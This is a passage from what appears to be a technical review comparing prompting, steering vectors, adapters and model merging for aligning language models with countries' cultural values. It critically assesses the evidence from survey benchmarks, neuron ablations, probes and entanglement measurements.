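2. Five copies of a model train on these answers, one per continent.
3. The merged model keeps all five versions of its feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes each token separately, and has a single copy of everything else. A gate sets the proportions from the prompt.
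4. For a question about Kenya, the five continental models each write a draft, and the merged model turns these into a Kenyan answer.

The gate computes softmax(hW_g), which gives five weights that add up to 1, as CuMA's router does with two. It needs no training because its starting values come from the model's own activations for prompts such as "You are a knowledge chatbot about Africa". The gate makes the result closer to a mixture than to a sum of task vectors, and it avoids permanently averaging the five models.

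The researchers first compared the gated model with TIES and another standard merge on held-out answers for each continent, and it scored highest on all five. GPT-4o had written those answers too, so the test measures agreement with GPT-4o's picture of each continent. A second test used real survey answers from 18 countries, with a score of 100 for a perfect match. For Llama 3.1 8B the averages were:

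| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 |
| Prompt asking for diverse perspectives | 66.4 |
| Joint training | 67.4 |
| Best-suited continental model for each question | 72.9 |
| Full system | 75.9 |
| Full system without the merged model | 70.6 |
| Full system without the drafts | 71.9 |

The merged model adds about five points and the drafts about four, so merging explains only part of the lead over joint training. The comparison with joint training is possible only for Llama, because the published joint-training row for Qwen is identical to Llama's prompting results.

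A system can also score well without matching the answers that people in a country prefer. A rival system called Modular Pluralism reached 73.8 for Llama, but the paper reports a correlation of −0.04 between its answers and those in the surveys. Cultural Palette's correlation was 0.56, which is better evidence that it tracks real opinion.

Even so, this is weak evidence for merging cultural values. Yuan and colleagues did not report survey scores for the standard merges, and all their training data came from GPT-4o. A more direct test would be to fine-tune one model per country on real survey answers, add the task vectors, and compare the result with a model trained jointly on the same answers, as Kanatas and colleagues did for music.

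## The case for prompting, and how the methods compare

A prompt works on any closed model, unlike steering, adapters and merging. An operator can read a prompt and correct or delete it, but nobody can tell from a steering vector's 4,096 numbers how it will change an answer about marriage. A prompt can also be reused with a newer model, while a vector or an adapter works only with the model it was made for.

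The other methods often don't clearly work better than prompting. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which proposes a new way to steer, says that existing methods "still struggle to outperform prompting". On cultural questions, Veselovsky and colleagues found that naming the country in the prompt worked better than their steering vectors almost everywhere. However, Cultural Embeddings beat a simple prompt on stories.

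### The record of cultural prompting

Tao and colleagues tested cultural prompting for 107 countries and territories. With GPT-4o, it cut the average distance between the model's point and a country's point on the Inglehart-Welzel map from 2.42 to 1.57. For Jordan, the distance fell from 4.10 to 0.36. But it rose from 2.40 to 3.94 for Taiwan and from 0.20 to 2.43 for Finland, which started so close that almost any change would have increased the distance. For GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, the prompt either failed to reduce the distance or increased it in 19–29% of countries.

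Results for newer models are similar. *The American Ghost in the Machine* (Luther and Brown, 2025) tested eight models on social psychologist Geert Hofstede's 24-question survey, which gives scores on six dimensions, such as individualism. Each question was asked 50 times, with prompts such as "You are an average person from Japan answering a survey question". The distance is the sum of the differences between the model's scores and the country's real scores on the six dimensions.

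| Country | GPT-5, no country named | GPT-5, country named | Change in total distance, all eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87 | 83 | −13% |
| India | 187 | 128 | −22% |
| Iran | 202 | 203 | +4% |
| Japan | 255 | 253 | −19% |
| China | 237 | 181 | −17% |
| France | 205 | 159 | +14% |

Over the six countries together, prompting reduced the distance by 24–25% for Mistral Large and DeepSeek-V3.1, 14% for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, 11% for Claude Opus 4, 6% for GPT-4 and 4% for GPT-4.1. It increased the distance by 38% for Llama 3.1, which had the best fit of all before prompting. (The paper's own percentages differ because it divides by the distance after prompting.)

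Some of the misses are large. When GPT-5 was told to answer as an Iranian, its scores were 203 points from Iran's but only 84 from China's. When told to answer as a French person, all eight models scored closer to the United States than to France. But the measure is coarse, because a one-step change in a model's average answer to one question, on a five-point scale, moves the dimension's score by 25 to 40 points. GPT-5's four-point gain for the United States therefore means little.

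The wording of the prompt matters too. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. The table shows how much closer the answers came to the survey than the model's default answers in English did, on a scale where the largest possible distance is 1. Negative numbers mean the answers were further from the survey than the default.

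| Model | Local language only | "I am from Kenya" | "Answer as if you are from Kenya" | "How do you think someone from Kenya would answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking for a forecast works better than role-play for every model except Claude, where the two tie. For GPT-5.4, it reduces the original distance of 0.343 by about a fifth. The distance could not fall to zero, because the researchers compared a single answer from the model with the spread of answers across a whole country.

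The gains were largest on religion and small or negative on trust in institutions, where GPT-5.4 failed to predict the unusually high trust that people in China report. Among countries, the gains were smallest for Britain, Canada and the United States, and Qwen's forecasts for all three were worse than its default answers. The models seem to predict broad contrasts between countries better than finer ones.

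Wedgwood and colleagues also tested three smaller models built for particular languages, and none beat GPT-5.4 or Gemini at forecasting. The Arabic model Jais moved 0.022 further from the survey answers in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco, while the four large models moved between 0.036 and 0.121 closer. These results favor prompting a strong general model over building a local one, though the local models' small size may explain much of the difference.

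Prompted models also make societies look too similar. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) compared four models' estimates with a survey of everyday norms. Even when the prompt named the society, every model underestimated the variation between societies. Prompting in the local language recovered 22–69% of the missing variation.

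### Language vectors in a competition

Prompting is far from perfect, but steering has had little effect in several direct tests. A team from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) ran one of these tests for its entry in SemEval-2026, a set of language technology competitions. The task included multiple-choice questions with options from different countries, such as which sport men in Ireland most like to watch.

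Al Ghussin, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *DFKI-MLT at SemEval-2026 TASK 7*, built a vector for each language by averaging a model's activations over 1,000 ordinary sentences in that language and subtracting the average for other languages. They then added the vector at layer 26 of Qwen2.5-72B and named the user's region in the prompt. The system answered 86.96% of the questions correctly and came seventh of 17, while the winner scored 96.78%.

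Very little of that score came from the vectors. In later tests, steering added at most 1.5 percentage points for any combination of language and region, and it lowered the score for others. The average gain was below half a point. Random vectors of a fixed length had almost no effect, so the language vectors did have some effect, but they did not reliably improve the score.

This is limited evidence against cultural vectors. The vectors came from language alone, and several Spanish-speaking regions shared one, so it could not help the model tell Mexico from Ecuador. The example about Ireland also names the country in the question, which leaves a vector little to add. Veselovsky and colleagues likewise found that vectors based on language had much less effect than vectors based on a stated country.

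### DISCA and its steering control

A harder test for steering comes from *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement*, which introduces a method called DISCA. The method relies on prompts but also needs the model's numerical score for each answer option. For a dilemma with options A and B, it works as follows:

1. Write four persona prompts for the country from World Values Survey data. Three describe age groups and one describes the whole population.
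2. Run the dilemma with each persona and once without any, and record the gap each time, which is the score for B minus the score for A.
3. Average the four personas' gaps and blend the result with the gap from the run without a persona.
4. Search for a small adjustment that no persona strongly opposes. Run the search twice, and keep less of the adjustment if the two results differ.
5. Blend the result with a running average of earlier decisions for the same country.

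If the personas' gaps are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, their average is 0.5, which leans toward B. If the gap without a persona is −0.3, DISCA moves the decision from A toward B.

The main test uses dilemmas in which a self-driving car can spare only one of two groups. From the model's choices, the researchers calculated six preferences, such as how often it spares the young over the old or the larger group over the smaller. The score is the straight-line distance between these six numbers and those from human participants in the same country. For Phi-4, a model with 14 billion weights, the averages over 20 countries were:

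| Method | Distance from human preferences |
|---|---|
| No country information | 0.454 |
| One prompt describing the country's values | 0.452 |
| Steering vector for the country | 0.430 |
| Six personas, averaged | 0.364 |
| DISCA | 0.346 |

The steering vector beat the single prompt but did much worse than averaging over personas. The researchers attribute this shortfall to using a single fixed direction, but they added it at only one layer and with one strength. They acknowledge that steering several layers or refining the contrasting prompts might have worked better.

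The scores measure cultural fit imperfectly. When the researchers gave DISCA personas from a random other country, the distance rose only from 0.356 to 0.357 for Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.395 to 0.412 for the 14B version, so most of the improvement doesn't depend on using the right country's personas. Step 5 may explain part of the improvement. By the last of the 310 dilemmas, the running average has a weight of 93%, which pulls different decisions together, and the paper notes that less extreme decisions score better on the distance measure. On two other tests of cultural values, naming the country or averaging the personas worked better than DISCA.

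### Steering and adapters on Gemma 3

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, compared a prompt, steering vectors and adapters as ways to make Gemma 3 12B's answers in English match those it gives in German, Spanish or Bulgarian. The test used facts that can have more than one valid answer, such as the citizenship of someone with two passports. Manev sampled many answers to each question and measured the distance between the English set and the set in the other language, where 0 means they are identical.

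The prompt told the model to adopt the perspective of a typical person born, raised and living in the country. Manev made the steering vectors by applying CAA to pairs of answers, one that the model preferred in English and one that it preferred in the other language. One set of LoRA adapters was trained on the same pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

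Manev trained another set of adapters on broader cultural preferences, using 50 everyday situations per language. One German item asks what to do with empty plastic bottles. Germans typically return them to a shop for the deposit, while the typical English-speaking choice is to put them in the recycling bin. Manev also used these situations to test whether the other methods had changed more than the model's answers to factual questions.

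The first column below gives each method's average result across nine test settings, and the second shows how much each method changed answers about ordinary facts that needed no correction.

| Method | Distance from the other language's answers | Change on ordinary facts | Culturally typical choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.597 | – | 32.7% |
| Persona prompt | 0.528 | 0.0034 | 86.0% |
| Steering | 0.531 | 0.0181 | 33.3% |
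| Adapter trained on facts | 0.531 | 0.0019 | 32.7% |
| Adapter trained on cultural preferences | 0.548 | 0.0015 | Not tested |

The prompt, the vectors and the fact-trained adapters did about equally well on the facts they were meant to change. The adapters trained on cultural preferences improved results in all nine settings, but by less on average. They helped even though their training topics, such as bottle deposits, are unrelated to the tested facts, such as citizenship. However, only two of the nine improvements were statistically significant, and some settings had only about eight test subjects per language.

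Steering had the largest side effects. In one Spanish setting, it worsened the answers for 234 ordinary subjects and improved them for 58. Prompting changed answers less and, on average, moved them in the intended direction.

The test in the last column strongly favors the prompt, so that column isn't decisive. The prompt tells the model to rely on what a typical German would consider natural, and the test questions are about typical German habits, such as recycling. The vectors and the fact-trained adapters learned from facts such as occupations and citizenship, which contain no information about recycling. Manev left out the preference-trained adapters because they had been trained on the same situations used in the test, and did not build a vector from those situations. The result shows that narrow training on facts doesn't produce a general German perspective, but a vector or an adapter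 with suitable training might.

### Why the comparisons disagree

One reason is that "prompting" can mean anything from a few words to a carefully tuned instruction. *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models* (Eren, Cook and colleagues, 2026) repeats the test by Tao and colleagues on five open models. It compares a handwritten prompt, "You are a citizen of X", with instructions found by an automatic search. A second model proposes instructions, and the software keeps those that bring the tested model closest to the survey. The table shows the average distance on the Inglehart-Welzel map. The optimized prompts were tested only on countries that the search had not used.

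| Model | No country | Handwritten prompt | Optimized prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

For Llama 4, the optimized prompt removed more than half of the distance that remained with the handwritten prompt. A steering method could easily beat "You are a citizen of X" on this model and still lose to the optimized prompt. In the DISCA experiments, six personas scored 0.364 with long descriptions and 0.460 with one-sentence descriptions, which was slightly worse than giving no country information. Steering scored 0.430.

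The results also depend on whether a test measures knowledge or values. Once a prompt names the country, a model can answer a survey partly from recall, and the better results for forecasts than for role-play suggest that models do so. Prompting should therefore do well on surveys, at least where the model knows the facts. It should have less of an advantage on questions that knowing a country's survey answers doesn't settle, such as the car dilemmas, where a paragraph about the country's values made almost no difference. Because a prompted model can rely on recall, a good survey score is also weaker evidence that it would apply those values to a task that doesn't ask about them.

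Finally, a single fixed vector is a weak version of steering. Al Ghussin and colleagues used layer 26 for every language, but later found that layers 2 and 3 worked best on the multiple-choice questions. *Steer Like the LLM* treats a prompt as a kind of steering and studies how it changes the activations. It sets a separate strength for each token, based on that token's activation, instead of adding the same amount everywhere. On tests of longer writing, the best versions of this method compared well with strong steering methods.

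The studies also tuned steering and prompting unequally. Manev tried 720 combinations of layer and strength for each steering setting but used only one persona prompt. The DISCA paper tests several prompts but describes only one setting for the steering vector. A fairer comparison would tune both methods on the same survey data and also test them together, for example by adding one of the value vectors from Dang and colleagues to a model whose prompt already names the country.

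## Whether models contain cultural directions

Better tuning can improve a steering vector only if the model contains a suitable direction. Many papers report that models encode culture, but this can mean three different things. For a sentence about ceviche, it can mean that the model's activations reveal the sentence is about Peru, that the model uses this information when it answers, or that researchers can change the answer as intended by shifting the activations toward Peru. Even if the activations reveal the country, the model may not use that information, and shifting them may change the answer in some other way or not at all.

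Each claim about cultural directions needs its own experiment. Training a classifier on a model's activations tests whether cultural information can be read from them. Switching off part of the model tests whether the model uses that information. Only steering tests whether changing it has the intended effect.

### Reading a country from the activations

The usual tool for reading activations is a linear probe. Researchers run labeled texts through the model, record an activation h for each, and train a vector w and a number b for every country. The probe gives country c the score

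s_c = w_c · h + b_c

and predicts the country with the highest score. The model itself doesn't change. Since the probe can only compute weighted sums, its success means that countries differ along directions in the activations, which steering also assumes.

*Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* trained such probes before building its Cultural Embeddings. It removed the country names from short statements about 22 countries, and the probe then predicted the country from Gemma 2 9B's residual stream. The probe reached a macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each country) of 53.2%, compared with 4.5% for guessing. A perfect score is impossible because some statements, such as "tea is popular", fit many countries.

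The probes did better in later layers but scored above 30% at every layer. Early layers contain little more than the words themselves, so telltale words such as the name of a dish probably explain part of the result. Training a second classifier on the text alone can check this.

In *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, Chelombitko, Chelombitko and Hämäläinen (2026) made this comparison with names from mythology. They listed 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, and found who fills each role in ten traditions, including Greek, Finnish and Mesopotamian. They then gave 18 open models sentences like "Zeus embodies the role of the supreme sky god" and trained probes to predict the tradition from the activations at the name. At each model's best layer, the probes were right 79% of the time on average. A classifier that saw only the letters of the names was right 60% of the time,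 and guessing would be right 10% of the time. Most of the probes' accuracy can therefore be matched from spelling alone, but the activations also contain other information about the tradition.

### Two searches for culture neurons

A probe is separate from the model, so the model may never use what the probe finds. Two teams looked for the parts that the model does use, and they disagree about where these are. Both studied neurons, mostly in the feed-forward blocks. A neuron is a single number m that the block computes for each token. It comes with a fixed vector u, and the block adds up all these vectors in proportion to their neurons' values:

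output = m₁u₁ + m₂u₂ + …

Each neuron therefore controls one small direction in the residual stream, and setting the neuron to zero removes that direction's contribution.

Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, selected neurons by when they are active:

1. Collect texts from six cultures (English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian), including proverbs, poems, slang and survey statements.
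2. For each neuron, measure the share of tokens in each culture's texts for which its value is above zero.
3. Divide the six shares by their sum to get proportions q, and compute the entropy −Σ q log q, which is low when the neuron is active mainly for one culture.
4. Keep the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.
5. Repeat the procedure with Wikipedia articles in the six languages, and remove any neuron that is also specific to the culture's language.

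For example, a neuron that is active on 40% of Persian tokens and 2% of tokens in each of the other five sets has proportions of 0.8 for Persian and 0.04 for each other set. Its entropy is 0.82. A neuron that is equally active on all six sets has the maximum entropy, 1.79.

Across four models, 56.7% of the culture neurons remained after step 5, most of them in the upper layers. Setting one culture's neurons to zero made the model worse at predicting text from that culture and had little effect on text from the others. Namazifard and Galke conclude that models store much of culture separately from language. But the comparison with Wikipedia doesn't isolate culture, because a neuron that is active on Danish slang but not on Danish encyclopedia articles would also remain after step 5. They also report that no neuron was specific to all six cultures, but selecting for low entropy practically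 guarantees this.

Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*, instead selected neurons by their effect on answers. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday life in 16 countries from a test called BLEnD. If P is the probability the model gives to the correct answer, a neuron's score is

score = m × ∂P/∂m

Multiplying a neuron's value by its slope estimates how much P would fall if the neuron were set to zero. A neuron with a value of 2 and a slope of 0.05 contributes about 0.10, or ten percentage points. To exclude neurons that only help with multiple choice, the researchers subtracted each neuron's score on the same options without the question. They also dropped neurons that mattered in a reading exercise whose answer was always a country name in the passage. They chose neurons using questions on food, work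 and sport, and tested them on questions about education, family and holidays.

The neurons they found made up less than 1% of the total and were mostly in the early and middle layers. The table shows what happened to Gemma 3 12B when the researchers switched off those that matter for culture in general, or an equal number of random neurons:

| Test | Guessing | Original model | Culture neurons off | Random neurons off |
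|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday knowledge (BLEnD) | 25.0 | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 |
| Cultural knowledge (CulturalBench) | 25.0 | 78.1 | 62.0 | 77.3 |
| Etiquette (NormAd) | 33.3 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 |
| Survey values (WorldValuesBench) | 49.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 |
| General common sense | 20.0 | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 |

This is good evidence that the model uses these neurons for cultural knowledge, but the evidence on values is much weaker. The survey score fell significantly in only three of the six models and rose slightly in two others. One of the three was Llama 3.1 8B, whose common-sense score also dropped from 77 to 52, so the damage to that model was general. The survey prompt also includes the country's name, so the survey partly tests knowledge.

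Yamamoto and colleagues then looked for neurons specific to one country. Switching off Mexico's neurons usually hurt answers about Mexico most and answers about Spain second most, which they attribute to the two countries' shared history. But answers about Spain were also the second most affected when they switched off China's neurons, so answers about Spain may just be easy to disrupt. Indonesia's neurons are a clearer case of overlap, because switching them off strongly affected answers about West Java, which is part of Indonesia. The etiquette test showed no clear pattern by country.

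Yu, Jeong and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of overlap in *Entangled in Representations* using Culturescope, a method that extracts cultural knowledge from a model's internal representations. According to Chelombitko and colleagues' summary, less documented cultures were less entangled with dominant ones because the models knew less about them. Low overlap therefore does not always mean that a model represents a culture well.

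### Why the neuron studies disagree

The two teams could both be right about where their neurons are, because their methods find different kinds. Namazifard and Galke's method finds neurons that are active in Danish or Persian text, regardless of their function. Upper layers turn the model's intermediate results into words of a particular language, so it makes sense that many of these neurons are near the output. Yamamoto and colleagues' method finds neurons that help the model choose the right answer to a question in English. That requires recalling facts, which earlier studies place mainly in feed-forward blocks.

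Yamamoto and colleagues repeated Namazifard and Galke's procedure on Gemma 3 12B, and their results conflict with the earlier ones on how cleanly culture separates from language. After they removed the language neurons, only 60 of 412 Danish culture neurons and 80 of 477 German ones were left, compared with 2,462 of 3,897 Chinese ones. The average of 56.7% may therefore hide large differences between cultures. Switching off the remaining neurons had little effect on the model's text prediction or its answers to cultural questions, and they suspect that most of the original culture neurons are really language neurons. The replication isn't decisive, because it used the chat version of the model, while Namazifard and Galke used the base version, and it asked the cultural questions only in English.

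For steering, evidence about which neurons contribute to a model's answers matters more than evidence about which neurons are active, and it suggests that there is no single neuron for a country. The top neuron for Iran contributed to the correct answer on only 38% of the Iranian questions that the researchers examined, and it also scored highly on questions about Azerbaijan. It seems more likely to store knowledge about the region than to make the model answer for Iran. A steering vector that does make the model answer for a country must combine many such directions or use something these neurons don't capture.

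### When the prompt contradicts the model

A model may use its cultural knowledge with one prompt and ignore it with another. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, wrote 9,261 scenarios from descriptions of etiquette in 75 countries. In one of them, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present. The custom there is to open it later. The model gives advice in its own words, and two other models judge whether the advice fits the documented custom. The percentages that did were:

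| What the prompt adds to the situation | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.7 | 40.4 | 51.9 |
| The country | 58.2 | 63.2 | 74.5 |
| The country and the true custom | 92.6 | 93.1 | 95.5 |
| The country and a false custom | 17.6 | 16.2 | 42.9 |

The models thus answer less accurately with a false sentence about Indonesian gifts than with no information. To find out why, the researchers blocked attention from every token after the user's message to the false sentence, so that those tokens could not take in information from it. Among scenarios that each model had answered correctly when given only the country, this raised the share of fitting answers from 17.6% to 85.7% in Gemma and from 25.5% to 88.9% in Llama.

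Arif and colleagues conclude that the models kept their knowledge but the false sentence overrode it. That must be true in some sense, because the weights had not changed, and a model that can't access a sentence is in nearly the same position as one that never received it. The location of the effect is more informative. Blocking attention to the false sentence only in layers 12–15 of Llama's 32 achieved 73% of the full effect, and doing so only in layers 18–23 of Gemma's 48 achieved 86%. A country vector added after these layers would come too late to keep the model from taking in the sentence, though it might still outweigh the sentence's influence.

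How much the false sentence changed a model's answers depended on how it was presented. When the prompt attributed it to a guide to local customs, only 5–8% of answers still fit the real custom. When the user expressed doubt about it, 43% of Llama's answers and 91% of Qwen's did. Since a single sentence can reverse a model's advice, advice that fits Indonesia is weak evidence of a stable preference inside the model.

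After fine-tuning on examples that correct false customs, 85–93% of the models' answers fit the real custom despite a false sentence in the prompt, even for countries that were not in the training data. Fine-tuning only on correct advice made the models more likely to follow false sentences. Fine-tuning mainly changed how much weight the models gave to the prompt, not how much they knew about each country.

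### Recognizing a name and producing it

After training their probes, Chelombitko and colleagues asked the same 18 models questions such as "In Finnish mythology, what is the name of the supreme sky god?" They also asked the models to choose among the names from all ten traditions.

| | Average of 18 models | Phi-4 | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe predicts the tradition from the name | 79% | 86% | 69% |
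| Model chooses the name from ten options | 67% | 86% | 95% |
| Model produces the name | 26% | 31% | 43% |

They conclude that the models represent the cultures but fail at the output step. If so, training on more Finnish text would help little with most of these failures. They recommend working on the output instead, for example by retrieving documents or training on cultural questions.

But the probe only tests whether the model recognizes Ukko as Finnish, because the name comes first in the probe's sentences and activations there depend only on the text so far. The question gives the tradition and the role, and the model has to produce the name. People often recognize names they could not have recalled, so a successful probe doesn't mean that the name was anywhere in the activations when the model needed it. The multiple-choice test doesn't show this either, because the options include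 the name.

The wrong answers also fit a failure of recall. When a model failed on all five wordings of a question, its wrong answers began with the same word only 1.1% of the time. If a model could recall "Ukko" but always replaced it with "Zeus", its wrong answers would be more consistent. This replacement does happen in the multiple-choice test, where models chose the Greek counterpart in about half their errors on Roman gods.

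The study's other argument for the output step comes from activation patching, where copying an activation from a question about one tradition into a question about another had the largest effect about 89% of the way through the network. But the activation may already contain the chosen name by then, so the experiment could be copying the answer. Veselovsky and colleagues ruled out answer copying in their patching test and found the effect of the country in the middle layers.

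Some names do seem to be in the model but out of reach of an English prompt. Asking in both English and a language of the culture raised the share of names that the models got right at least once by 8 points over the better single language. (An operator would still have to decide which answer to believe.)

On either account, a country vector is a poor fix for these failures. The question already mentions Finnish mythology, so a Finland vector adds no new information, and one fixed vector can't supply 27 different names. As in Veselovsky and colleagues' tests, such a vector should help most when the model can give the local answer but the prompt doesn't make clear which country the user means. A probe's accuracy therefore doesn't reliably predict how well steering will work.

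### Directions for knowledge and directions for values

For cultural knowledge, all three claims now have some evidence, though from different models and methods. Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026) come closest to testing them together in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*. They used an SAE to find features that respond to particular cultures even when the wording or task format changes. Removing these features made the models worse at cultural tasks, and steering along them changed the cultural knowledge in the generated text.

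Zou and colleagues call the features necessary for cultural reasoning and steering with them sufficient to change what the model generates. Neither term implies much precision, since removing a feature can lower performance without eliminating it, and steering can change the text without making it correct. Earlier steering results were also imprecise. Said and Shock's vectors clearly moved text toward African countries, but Veselovsky and colleagues' Turkish vector produced a Syrian dip. It seems well established that models contain directions for cultural knowledge, but less so that each country has its own. In the SAE analysis in *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, for example, China, Japan, South Korea and Thailand share a feature for places in China.

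The evidence that country directions carry values is much weaker. Most of the features in that analysis concern food, places, nationalities and institutions. The best evidence from inside the models comes from Arif and colleagues, who averaged each country's activations and compared the distances between these averages with the distances between countries in the World Values Survey. For the 43 countries in both sets, the correlations were 0.34 in Llama, 0.28 in Gemma and 0.52 in Qwen. But countries with similar values also tend to have similar languages, religions and incomes, any of which could bring their activations closer together. The scenarios also differed by country, so the distances partly reflect which customs the scenarios' source describes.

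There is some evidence from neurons that etiquette is at least partly separate from factual knowledge. Yamamoto and colleagues repeated their search on Gemma 3 12B using etiquette questions, and only 1,347 of the roughly 8,000 neurons they found were also in the original set. Switching off the neurons that were only in the etiquette set lowered the etiquette score from 55.4 to 50.5, but everyday knowledge only from 64.2 to 62.2. Switching off the neurons that were only in the knowledge set was not selective in this way and lowered both scores. Judging etiquette apparently draws on cultural facts and on something else, which is not necessarily values.

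None of this shows that a country's direction encodes that country's values. If it did, a Peruvian vector built from texts about food and names should also make a model less likely to say that most people can be trusted, even when the prompt doesn't mention Peru, and a Norwegian vector should make it more likely to. Dang and colleagues' vectors shift answers about values, but each represents a value, such as how much religion matters, rather than a country. Steering with one of these vectors can also shift answers about other values.

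## Whether steering one value leaves the others alone

A vector that makes a model's answers less religious may also make them more trusting or more tolerant of abortion. These side effects matter when the goal is to match a particular country, because each country has its own combination of values. Dang and colleagues tested for them in three small models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, by steering each model along one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map and measuring how far it moved on the other.

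### Dilemmas for the two axes

The researchers used 600 dilemmas based on the map's ten questions, with 200 each about family, work and the law. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the candidates, and the researchers chose which to keep, using half to build the vectors and half for testing. They built the vector for traditional versus secular-rational values by contrastive activation addition (CAA), comparing each dilemma followed by its secular option with the same dilemma followed by its traditional option. They used the other dilemmas to build a second vector, for survival versus self-expression.

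The researchers steered the four layers where the vectors changed answers most, which were in the first half of Llama and around the middle of Qwen and Gemma. The effect leveled off at a steering strength α of about 0.5 to 0.6, so a single vector can move a model only partway across the map.

As a check that the dilemmas measure the intended values, 65 Vietnamese respondents answered the ten survey questions and 30 matching dilemmas, three per question. The paper counts six of the ten questions as significantly related to the dilemma choices. The correlation for trust, one of the six, is negative (−0.30), so respondents who said they trust people apparently chose the trusting option less often.

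The other five are the importance of God, respect for authority, children's independence, abortion and homosexuality. Of these, only homosexuality belongs to the survival versus self-expression axis. The dilemmas about happiness, petitions and economic security did not track people's survey answers, so movement on that axis is hard to interpret.

### Prompt, vector and both

The target countries were Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam. A short prompt, "You are a person born in [country]", reduced the distance to a country's position by at most 0.23 and increased Llama's distance for three of the four countries. A longer prompt described a named person, such as Aarav from India, whose survey answers matched the country's averages. The table shows distances averaged over the four countries.

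| Model | No country | Long prompt | Long prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.15 | 2.04 | 1.59 |
| Qwen3 4B | 3.11 | 2.70 | 0.50 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 3.19 | 1.99 | 1.41 |

Adding the vector helped all three models and brought Qwen close to every target. Dang and colleagues report that the combination also beat the vector alone on average, but they list no distances for the vector alone. The comparison favors the vector, because they tuned α for each country and did not tune the prompt. The prompt also seems to contain an error, perhaps because the researchers read the scale backwards. It describes the average Mexican as "Not at all happy" and the average Dane as "Not very happy", although surveys usually find both populations fairly happy.

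Adding the vector worsened Gemma's fit for two countries, raising its distance from 1.19 to 1.63 for Denmark and from 1.18 to 1.67 for Vietnam. In all three kinds of dilemma, Gemma with both prompt and vector was closer to Denmark than the default model was on the traditional versus secular axis, but further away on the other axis. One would expect this if steering can't move the two axes separately.

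### The entanglement ratio

Dang and colleagues measure this side effect with the entanglement ratio, the size of the shift on the other axis divided by the size of the shift on the target axis:

E = |shift on the other axis| / |shift on the target axis|

If steering moves a model 0.50 on the target axis and 0.36 on the other, E is 0.36 / 0.50 = 0.72, and the model's movement on the map is about 36 degrees off the intended direction. E would be 0 if steering left the other axis alone and 1 if it moved the model equally on both.

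| Model | Intervention | All dilemmas | Family | Law | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Vector | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Llama | Prompt and vector | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Qwen | Vector | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
| Qwen | Prompt and vector | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| Gemma | Vector | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Gemma | Prompt and vector | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.89 |

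With the vector alone, the ratio is between 0.72 and 0.81. Adding a prompt lowers it to 0.53 for Llama but changes it little for the other two models. Llama's improvement is uncertain, since its ratio with the prompt has a standard deviation of 0.19. The paper doesn't specify whether it measures the combined shift from the default model or from the prompted one. If it measures from the default model, the ratio partly depends on where the four countries lie on the map.

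The ratio ignores the direction of each shift, so it can hide shifts in the wrong direction. With the self-expression vector at α = 0.2, Llama moved 0.17 to 0.26 toward survival values in all three kinds of dilemma, the opposite of the intended effect. Qwen moved toward self-expression in dilemmas about work and toward survival in those about the law. These shifts nearly cancelled out, leaving an overall shift of only 0.0013 on the target axis. Even a small shift of 0.1 on the other axis would then give a ratio of about 77, so Qwen's ratio of 0.81 presumably comes from other steering strengths or another way of averaging.

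A high ratio might not require a link between the two kinds of values. All three models start in the secular, self-expressive corner of the map, so anything that makes their answers less decisive pulls the probabilities toward 50% on every dilemma and moves the models back along both axes. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much of the ratio comes from disturbing the model in any direction, but the paper reports no such test. However, a negative α moved the models the other way, which counts against this explanation because disturbance alone should make their answers less decisive whatever the sign of α.

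### Are people's values coupled in the same way?

The researchers suggest that the models have learned a real link between the two axes. An earlier version of the work, *Cultural Value Alignment Via Latent Activation Steering in Large Language Models* (Dang and Masud, 2026), reported ratios of 0.7 to 0.9 and called them a "critical validation" of how the models map human values. It argued that economic development makes societies both more secular and more self-expressive, and that countries' scores on the two axes correlate at 0.474. The later version is more cautious. It calls the coupling "not necessarily an artifact" and treats it as a limit on control, but still holds that the models mirror human data.

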